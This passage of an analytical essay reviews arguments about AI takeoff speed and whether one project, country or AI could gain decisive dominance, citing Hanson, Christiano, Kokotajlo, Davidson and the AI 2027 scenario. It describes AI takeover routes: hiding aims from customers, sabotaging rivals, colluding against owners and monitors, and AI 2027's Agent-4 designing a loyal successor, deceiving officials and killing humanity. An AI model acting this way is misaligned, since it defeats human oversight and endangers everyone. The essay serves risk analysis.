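Hall holds the rate of improvement constant while the workforce grows more than 150,000-fold. After two years the AIs are doing eleven times as much research as at the start, so by his own estimate of what each researcher contributes, progress should be about eleven times as fast. Diminishing returns might cancel this out, but Hall doesn't show that they would. Whether they do depends on the returns to research, r, which his economic argument doesn't settle.

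Hall's earlier paper, *Self-improving AI* (2007), gives a different reason to expect a slower takeoff. Many AI researchers dismissed unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy" because every program designed to improve itself had eventually stopped improving. Hall replies that the scientific community has improved its own understanding without any obvious limit. An individual scientist may get stuck in a mistaken way of thinking, but others start from different assumptions, and eventually some of them make progress. He concludes that self-improvement can become unlimited only once AIs reach the level of research scientists and there is a community of them.

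But a community of AIs can have a single owner. A company that trains one AI capable of research can run many copies of it. The copies might share blind spots, which would make them less useful than an equal number of independent scientists, but they would all work for one project. Hall also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That prediction has held up poorly, since AI was writing useful software well before driverless trucks were common.

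Trade doesn't prevent a trader from becoming dominant either. An AI that sold its services could spend the income on more computers and research. Tomasik suggests that an AI could spread effectively by becoming a software product that lots of people want to install. It might then quietly sabotage rival AI projects, hack into other computers or persuade people to give it access to sensitive control systems. He thinks this kind of takeover is more plausible than one by a rapidly self-improving superintelligence, and that an AI of human ability might manage it.

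### Weaker systems come first

Paul Christiano expects AI to become far more capable than people, but he expects weaker AI to have changed the world by then. He argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If an incredibly intelligent AI would transform the economy and warfare, a slightly less intelligent one would have almost as large an effect sooner. Whoever builds the first superintelligence will therefore have rivals whose companies and armies already use very capable AI.

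Christiano turned this into a prediction, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 5% for Hanson's fifteen-year doubling. The prediction remains open because world output has not come close to doubling in four years. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

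Investment could produce the same gradual pattern. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Hall compares AI with aviation, which attracted almost no money before about 1910. Once people realized aeroplanes worked, investors and engineers entered the field, their results attracted more money, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes. If AI follows this path, the first impressive systems will attract many competitors long before anyone has a superintelligent one.

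Gradual progress might still be too fast for the rest of the world to adapt to. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, measured by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is still dangerously steep.

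Three years may be too short for most companies to reorganize around AI or for armies to replace their equipment. The weaker systems would exist, as Christiano says, but they might not have spread far enough to protect anyone. Slow adoption might also prevent his four-year doubling of world output, even if AI itself improved without a jump.

A jump could still happen if developers were missing one important piece. For example, every known way of solving some part of AI research might take impractical amounts of computing power until somebody finds a vastly more efficient algorithm. The whole system might then suddenly become much more capable. Economically important examples of such jumps are hard to find, which favours Christiano's view.

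Grace (2018) collected the arguments for such a discontinuity and found none very compelling. She added that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject gave local takeoff a substantial probability. She also thought that a group or an AI could take over the world without a sudden jump, though this seemed less likely to her.

### Law, competition and ownership

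Firms and governments are already much more powerful than any individual, and Hanson argues that in many ways they are smarter too. Outsiders mostly keep them under control without understanding how they work inside. People can sue a company that harms them or stop buying from it, and politicians can act against it. Hanson accepts that these methods sometimes fail, and that there have been wars, thefts and revolutions. But no organization has destroyed the world, and he asks why law, competition, social norms and politics couldn't restrain organizations that run on AI.

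*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's expectation that some AI ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, in which the owners lose control. He thinks people as a whole would be fine as long as each venture was only a small part of the world.

Hanson, Hall and Christiano expect many capable AI projects for different reasons, but their arguments all imply that robots and computers will belong to many owners, each with a reason to keep control of their own. The owner of a warehouse full of robots doesn't want a stranger, human or machine, to take them over. In time, owners will also have their own AI to inspect software, detect intruders and watch other AIs. A rogue system would have to defeat all these defences, not just people with ordinary computers.

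*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that the comparison with organizations fails because AI could become far more intelligent than organizations are. It describes a hypothetical system cleverer than a hundred John von Neumanns thinking a hundred times as fast as people do. Such a system wouldn't need to take part in the human economy, since it could build a more productive one of its own.

A commenter on the essay objects that one AI can be that dominant only after a local takeoff, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control it earlier. This is a good objection, and supporters of the single-winner view have to describe a failure that happens while the AI is still weak enough to stop.

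Another commenter argues that developers have neither good ways to measure dangerous abilities nor automatic cut-offs that stop training when a model passes some limit. Even with both, managers might look at a promising new model, find nothing obviously wrong and continue. A defender of Hanson's position answers that businesses track revenue in great detail and would quickly notice if customers were unhappy. But an AI planning a takeover would have no reason to upset customers first. Competition punishes bad behaviour that buyers can see, and a system that hid its aims and did excellent work would gain customers.

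Hanson lists further conditions that a local takeoff would have to meet:

- The project must stop others from using its key innovation during the takeoff.
- The system must manage its own enormous internal coordination problems.
- It must be an agent with its own plans and goals, not just a tool.

The last condition is no longer much of an obstacle, because companies deliberately build and sell AI agents. Coordination is a bigger obstacle. Copies of one model might have fewer conflicts of interest than human employees, but they would still have to divide the work, check it and correct one another's mistakes.

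Trade restrains a powerful system only as long as others can enforce contracts and property rights or have something it needs. Today a company buys steel instead of stealing it partly because the police would intervene and partly because it will want more steel next year. An AI that could defeat the police and make its own steel would have neither reason. Horses did much of the world's transport work until engines did it better, and the economy kept growing without them. If people's work lost its value in the same way, they would have to live on what they owned, and they would need someone to protect that property.

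Other AI systems might enforce laws that protect people's property. If there were many systems with roughly equal power, they or their owners would need rules for settling disputes, and if one system robbed humans, the others would have reason to fear being robbed next. Some kind of law would therefore probably survive, but it might not protect everyone. Colonial governments enforced contracts among settlers while taking land from people who couldn't resist. Law is thus a good safeguard while people, or AI systems that obey them, still have much of the power to enforce it, but it can't ensure that they keep that power.

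### Would knowledge still spread?

Power also stays dispersed because rivals learn from the leader. In a 2024 podcast debate, Hanson said that growth depends on both invention and diffusion, typically more on diffusion. It is hard for a small part of the world to grow much faster than the whole. Some have done so for a while, but their advantage didn't last.

Yudkowsky considered the same pattern in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Even if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the leading country doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because other countries can easily import what it learns. His example was China, whose economy was then growing by about 8% a year, compared with about 3% in Australia. The gaps became much larger where societies had little contact, as with Europe and the Americas before Columbus.

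Much of this knowledge spreads between companies and countries when engineers change jobs, publish papers and talk to friends who work elsewhere. A project whose research staff were mostly copies of its own AI would have fewer people who could take knowledge to other organizations, and the copies wouldn't resign to join a competitor. A discovery by one copy could reach all the others almost immediately. So if diffusion matters more than invention, these differences could give the project a big advantage, and Hanson's premise would support a local takeoff.

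Rivals would still have other ways to learn. They could train their own systems on the outputs of the leader's AI, or pay hackers to steal the model. They could also make the same discoveries independently, particularly if they had similar AI working on similar problems. The leader could make copying harder by not selling access to its best systems, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its computers. A government-backed project, or one that needed only a few months to build a decisive lead, might accept that loss.

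### Could the AI systems collude?

Having many owners won't help if their AI systems cooperate against them. Suppose a plot requires ten systems with different owners, and each system has a 20% chance of exposing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none exposes it is about 11%. If all ten are copies of one model and always make the same decision, the chance is 80%. The number of independently built systems therefore matters more than the number of owners.

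Dispersed ownership offers some protection against collusion among AI systems, but nobody knows how much. Systems with different goals would have trouble colluding because each would have to trust the others to share the gains, and any of them might do better by warning its owner. Owners could encourage such warnings by having systems from different developers check one another. But AI systems might be able to verify one another's promises by inspecting code, which human conspirators can't do. Systems from different developers may also share flaws if their training was similar.

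### How the 2008 predictions have fared

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI would develop as well as how takeoff would go, and some of those disagreements can now be checked. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* takes its predictions from the book of their debate, which contains material from 2008 to 2013. It includes only questions that strong evidence has since addressed, and compares how surprised a believer in each man's view would have been by what happened.

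| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before emulations of human brains? | Probably | Emulations are slightly more likely to come first | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become more alike | Hanson |
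| Will improvements to one project's AI help other projects? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can the right design do without most human knowledge? | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few deep insights or many small ones? | A few | Many | Probably Hanson, depending on how one reads the claims |

The result on computing power is among the clearest. Yudkowsky estimated in the debate that a mind about as clever as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps one from 1996. Deep learning took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose developers trained it on graphics chips, which let them build a much larger model. The computing power used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020.

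The evidence on whether AI systems need to learn from human knowledge is mixed. AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as support for his view. But DeepMind's later system for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, started by learning from human play, and language models learn from a large fraction of everything people have written.

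*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, though different weightings could produce anything from a tie to a clear win for him. The sample is small, and one person chose the predictions, judged them, and skimmed parts of the book that seemed irrelevant. The essay was also written when GPT-4 was among the most capable systems.

As evidence for its verdict on sharing, the essay notes that people can merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their internal numbers. One commenter replies that this works only for that kind of model. Two language models can learn from each other's outputs but can't directly exchange what they know, and developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones. Whether power stays dispersed depends more on whether rivals can use one another's techniques, which they clearly have done. But they did so while researchers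 published freely and moved between companies, so this is weak evidence about a secretive project that has automated its research.

Another commenter thinks Yudkowsky has a clear advantage on how soon AI would arrive and how general its designs would be, while Hanson has a clear advantage on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. If advanced AI requires enormous investment, a small team in a basement is unlikely to take over the world. But only a few companies and governments could then afford to compete, which partly undermines Hanson's wider case.

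None of these predictions tests a takeoff directly. Yudkowsky expects progress to work differently once AI passes a certain threshold, so Hanson's good record before the threshold doesn't show that he will be right after it. That record still gives some reason to prefer his method, which was to rely on economic ideas that had already been used to make successful predictions.

Hanson's expectations about timing deserve less confidence. In the 2024 debate he said it was "not at all crazy" to think that people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. He measures progress by the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people. This measures economic impact reasonably well, but it could miss a system that became very good at AI research before it replaced many workers.

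### A gradual route to a singleton

In Tomasik's view, AI takes off gradually but a single ruler eventually emerges. He was once inclined towards Yudkowsky's view, but in early 2014 a friend persuaded him that computing power was a severe constraint, so AI would probably improve slowly and spread through society. Many systems of similar ability might then keep one another in check, "at least for a while".

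He gives two reasons why this balance might not last. The first is that human rulers depend on soldiers and officials who may turn against them, whereas a computer can reprogram its servants to want to obey. As an AI gained authority, it would be less likely to lose it through internal rebellion, and only an outside attack could remove it. The second is that competition can end in a singleton, if one faction conquers the rest or the factions reach a lasting agreement to cooperate, but a stable singleton doesn't turn back into competition.

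If there were a 1% chance each year that competition ended permanently, the chance of a singleton within a century would be about 63%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 10%. Over a long enough period, even a small constant risk makes a singleton nearly certain, but the risk could fall if owners improved their defences or reached agreements that preserved their independence. A singleton also might not be permanent. Tomasik notes that one based on cooperation between factions that still disagreed could break down.

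## The case that a modest lead grows into dominance

A third view accepts much of what Hanson and Christiano say. In this view, AI improves gradually, many projects take part, and none makes a sudden jump. One side still ends up far ahead because its initial lead becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. That side could be a company, a state, or the AI that either relies on.

### Why an ordinary lead might be enough

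In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) starts from Christiano's expectation that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. He argues that even then there is at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, will be able to take over the world if it chooses to.

He compares armies from different dates using the Elo ratings that rank chess players, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 had roughly that advantage over the entire world of 1910, and that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete about a decade later. If a thirty-year lead was enough for conquest then,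 and change becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.

The ratings are guesses, and an army sent back in time would need supplies. The world of 1910 might not have been able to provide enough fuel and steel for Germany's 1939 army, so its tanks could have stopped before they conquered much. Better weapons also don't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan. The thirty-year figure comes from states that were already among the largest in the world. A company with a hundred-thousandth of world output would presumably need a much longer lead.

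The Spanish conquests are a better example of a small group winning. In the discussion that Grace hosted, one participant pointed out that a few hundred men conquered a large empire at least twice, under Cortés and then Pizarro. Others replied that the Spaniards took rulers hostage, brought diseases they were immune to, and gained many local allies, so their technology may not have been decisive. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have human allies too. That seems right, but the AI's success would then depend on how divided its opponents were, as well as how many years ahead it was.

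Hanson objects that a winning project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo uses a toy model to show how a project might win without doing so. In the model, every project can use all public discoveries, plus any it has made and kept secret. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 discoveries a year, the leading project adds 20 secret ones, and its nearest rival adds 10. After five years the leader can use 5,100 discoveries and the rival 5,050, even though the leader made only about 2% of the total.

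A modest lead can grow into dominance only if the leader keeps its secrets. Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up research far more than leaks and spying, which still involve people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thinks secrets leak much more from a whole economy than from one AI project. The leading companies could "go quiet" for several years and live on funding from investors, a parent company or a government.

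In his illustration, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks cut the gap to six months. He compares this with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But his assumptions give a lead of 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years his argument requires.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found a bigger mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage), he writes that his original argument was wrong because it confused a project's lead in ideas with its lead in time, meaning how long its rivals would need to catch up. When everyone speeds up, rivals can close the same lead in ideas in less time.

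Suppose a project has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the project is a year ahead. If public research speeds up and the rival starts gaining 1,000 ideas a year, the project's 100 secret ideas give it a lead of only about five weeks. The project would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind represents public research. He concludes that if a leader gets most of its ideas from everyone else, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead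 into a thirty-year one would have been during the twentieth century.

He still thinks a decisive advantage is possible if research is concentrated enough. He thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one, though he doesn't explain the figure. His correction means that a lead compounds only when the leader's progress comes mostly from its own work. An economic version of the argument starts from that assumption.

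### Could one country outgrow the world?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

Under ordinary exponential growth it couldn't. If all countries double their output every thirty years, their relative sizes never change. Davidson argues that AI able to do both mental and physical work would alter this, because a country could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly. If it does, an economy's output might follow this equation:

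Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the economy's starting size and t is time. The percentage growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times the current size, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. If k = 0.05 and time is in years, an economy that starts at size 2 initially grows at 10% a year, while one that starts at size 1 initially grows at 5%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
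|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 2.0 | 101 |

The smaller economy reaches a size of 2 in year 10, so it is always ten years behind. As with the two cars, the lead in time stays the same while the distance between them grows. Like Bostrom's equation with falling recalcitrance, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which is year 10 for the larger economy, so it must break down before then.

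Growth doesn't have to become nearly that extreme for a modest lead to turn into dominance. In Davidson's example, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both economies eventually double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

All this assumes that the two countries neither trade nor learn from each other. Davidson considers what happens when they do.

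Countries that trade extensively with one another grow as one economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if all other countries traded with one another, their 75% would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Davidson thinks AI could raise its share that far. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and a similar eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States about 72%. The same rise would give China two thirds. The precedent is weak, though, because Britain took four centuries and never came close to half.

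A bloc could reach the threshold sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5% of world output. If any one of them left, the bloc would lose its majority.

No country can make everything it needs. For example, the machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two thirds. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share, so it could still outgrow the rest. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

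He isn't convinced that the cost would stop a determined leader, because rapid growth would soon make up for it. An economy that doubled every year would recover from a two-thirds loss in nineteen months, or in eleven days if it doubled every week. But a government might have to decide before growth was that fast. Losing two thirds of output would be far worse than the Great Depression, so gradual withdrawal is easier to imagine.

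Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to make discoveries, while others can copy them, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI techniques have spread in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks OpenAI made o1, an early reasoning model, much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Other countries can also take apart any robot they manage to buy.

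The leading country's own companies would make it harder to stop other countries from learning its technology. When an American firm sells advanced robots to a German firm, both profit, and neither has much reason to care that other German firms also get a chance to learn how the robots work. The American government would have to ban many such sales and accept a smaller economy at first in return for a larger share of the world economy later. Davidson also expects most new manufacturing to take place abroad, where most of the existing factories and workers are.

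He suggests two situations in which a government might try hard enough. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to run the country, or the United States and its allies might extend their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian states. He is unsure whether diffusion would defeat even such an effort.

Kokotajlo's point about leaks is relevant here. If the leader designs products 100 times as fast as before, foreign engineers who need a year to copy one will have an obsolete version by the time they finish. However, they would probably have AI too. If it were only slightly worse than the leader's, copying would speed up almost as much as inventing, and copying is usually easier. So the leader needs its AI to stay far better than anyone else's for as long as it is building up its industry.

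If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. After seven such rounds, two people would be left. Members of a winning bloc might foresee this and decide not to set the precedent. Davidson replies that they might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make binding promises not to split. He is more persuaded by two other replies, that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

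### Unclaimed resources and nuclear weapons

A country could also gain by taking resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system's energy would have a far larger economy than any limited to Earth. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources. Rivals would have strong reasons to object, but the first country to reach them might have a large advantage.

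Even a division of the solar system in proportion to output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology has given one country 90% of world output. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, others will gradually catch up. If it has taken 90% of the solar system by then, they can copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources.

Davidson deliberately leaves out military questions, which is a serious gap if the aim is to show a route to a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is already many times larger than Russia's or North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A leader would have to turn its wealth into defences or weapons that made retaliation ineffective, and its rivals might see this coming and attack first.

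### A company, its government and its AI

Davidson also considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might gain one by automating its research before anyone else, then using its superior products to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals.

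Such a company would control nearly all of the world's mental labour, but it would still need more than half of the physical capital, such as factories and machines. Davidson estimates the world's stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in time. Davidson estimated that capital would double once a year immediately after AI can do everything people can, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the nine months should start after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software. Better technology might then allow faster doubling, so he now considers the company's chances somewhat higher.

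A company has one advantage over a country because a single management can refuse trades that would help competitors. But its own government could shut it down or take it over, and would have strong security reasons to do so, since the company could use its factories to make weapons.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano agreed with him that major powers might pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, but not that smaller entities such as companies might. Kokotajlo answers that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it, helped by better technology and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually also imagines that AIs the company built or bought have already taken over the company.

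A state seeking dominance has territory, taxes and an army, but it has to coordinate many firms with interests of their own. A company is easier to coordinate but starts with little physical power. An AI may own nothing, but if it controls the decisions of a company that controls a state, it benefits from everything they have. Any argument that the state could outgrow the rest of the world then also applies to the AI. The AI's chances are still lower than the state's, because it must also want power and avoid discovery while gaining it.

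### From a lead of three months to a robot economy

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, describes such a takeover in detail. It centers on two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power for AI and DeepCent has 10%. DeepCent is two months behind, even though it has stolen one of OpenBrain's models. With AI's help, algorithms improve 25 times as fast at OpenBrain, and ten times as fast in China, as they would with human researchers alone. American security officers then catch the last Chinese spy, and by November the gap is three months. The lead can grow when measured in months as well as in discoveries, because OpenBrain makes most of its advances itself and keeps them secret.

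By September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 at about 50 times the speed of human thought. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because DeepCent is so close behind. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 soon advises senior officials, the most powerful members of Congress and military leaders.

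In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones in which AI plans production and most regulations don't apply. Investors contribute trillions of dollars. Displaced workers move in for the high salaries, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build the factories. The factories produce some weapons and consumer goods, but most of their output is more manufacturing capacity. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

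The two AIs then make a deal. In 2029 they propose a peace agreement under which both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe it will serve both nations, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals. By 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and people have become an obstacle. Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

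The scenario assumes very fast industrial growth. The robot economy of 2028 would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. The scenario compares the factory conversions to those of the Second World War, and notes that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, although cars can't build another factory.

The scenario also assumes that people agree to almost everything. "AI 2027" says the story doesn't need superhuman persuasion and would work if Agent-5 were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is believable for the committee's decision, since its members already want to continue. It is harder to believe that two rival governments, along with their armies, investors and voters, would keep agreeing for more than two years. In the scenario, OpenBrain's net approval rating in July 2027 is −35%.

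The scenario's dates are roughly the ones Kokotajlo and Lifland considered most likely, although the authors' median estimates at publication were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. The argument depends much more on how fast the takeoff is than on when it starts, because a three-month lead is worth little unless research runs many times faster than it does now.

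### When people lose control

People in AI 2027 keep their official positions almost until the end, but they lose effective control much earlier. By June 2027, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully. In November, the company relies on older AI systems to monitor Agent-5, but some are too weak to do this and Agent-4 is colluding with it. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup by then, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits and becomes more useful to them.

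The million robots a month come a year later. The AI gains control of decisions first and uses that control to obtain the robots, which eventually let it survive without people. Protecting the robots from hackers would have come too late, because the governments that ordered them were already following the AI's advice.

In the alternative ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. The United States combines its AI projects and brings in outside researchers, who help build a superintelligence that obeys senior company and government officials. China's AI is still misaligned, but it has less computing power, so the Americans can secure its cooperation by offering it resources in deep space. The lead and the industrial growth work much as they do in the other ending, but a small committee holds the power. Astral Codex Ten expects such a group to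 be too divided to run a crushing dictatorship and calls its rule "technofeudalism".

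## Whether AI research speeds itself up

Both the single-winner view and the compounding-lead view depend on AI making AI research much faster. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI ones would probably speed up progress. But progress might not keep accelerating, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary laboratory that never gets new chips. At first it can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months,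 so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half with each doubling, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In theory, the number of doublings reaches infinity after eight months.

The difference between the two cases comes down to r. For software efficiency to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. The time per doubling changes by this factor:

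2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The factor is below 1, so that progress accelerates, whenever r is above 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. With a first doubling of one month, the formula gives these results:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
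|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 14.5 months | 53.5 months |
| 1 | The same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 4 days | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 11 hours | 2.7 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years it has taken a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) to produce just one jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At r = 1.5, the first such jump would take 4.4 months and the second about two weeks.

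Progress could be fast for a while even if r were below 1. At r = 0.7, the first five doublings would take less than ten months and make software about 30 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to a year of AI progress today, including gains from new hardware. The progress would also start from systems that could already do all AI research.

### What the formula leaves out

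A thousand researchers rarely get as much done in a day as one researcher does in a thousand days, because some of them duplicate work or wait for one another's results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent this with an exponent, λ, that is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a workforce 1,000 times as large makes progress only about 32 times as fast. Estimates of r from past growth already include this effect, so it doesn't change whether progress accelerates, but it does make the acceleration gentler. With r = 1.5, ten doublings take 6.3 months if λ is 0.5, compared with 4.4 months if λ is 1.

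Training time is a more obvious problem. By the fourth month at r = 1.5, software efficiency is doubling every few days, but a new leading model takes about three months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, it could train its next model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective compute. In this example, about a third of the doublings go towards shortening training. Laboratories can also improve the tools around a model, or fine-tune it, without starting again. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that training time would stop the loop, but using efficiency gains to shorten training means that capability would grow more slowly than the table suggests.

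The formula also treats r as constant, but r must eventually fall to zero, because what a fixed set of chips can do has some limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to be only slightly above human ability. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could raise effective compute by about thirteen orders of magnitude before reaching the limit, or roughly four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

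AI might also speed up only part of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how this could cause a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that process need almost no computing power, the total falls by no more than half. Progress then stalls until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a result is easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster, and less where checking requires an expensive training run.

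### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r for a fully automated laboratory. Researchers estimate it from the past instead, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the human research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected these central estimates:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning Atari and similar tasks from less data | 1.6 |
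| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

All but the last figure come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to today's leading systems, and its range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure is their own rough calculation. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year.

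They then adjust for what the estimates miss. Methods that improve a model after its main training might double r, and so might new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. Their best guess for the present is therefore 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips, because past improvements all happened while computing power was growing. These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move a typical estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

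Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made their own estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability was above 1, but the ranges also included values below it. They warn that the data on both research effort and its results are very imperfect. For example, a count of researchers doesn't measure changes in how good they are.

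A 2025 model by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, which Davidson and colleagues cite, has a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take two and a half months at the top of that range and nearly 1,500 years at the bottom. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop accelerates at about 50%, which seems a fair reading of such evidence.

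### Whether scarce compute stops the loop

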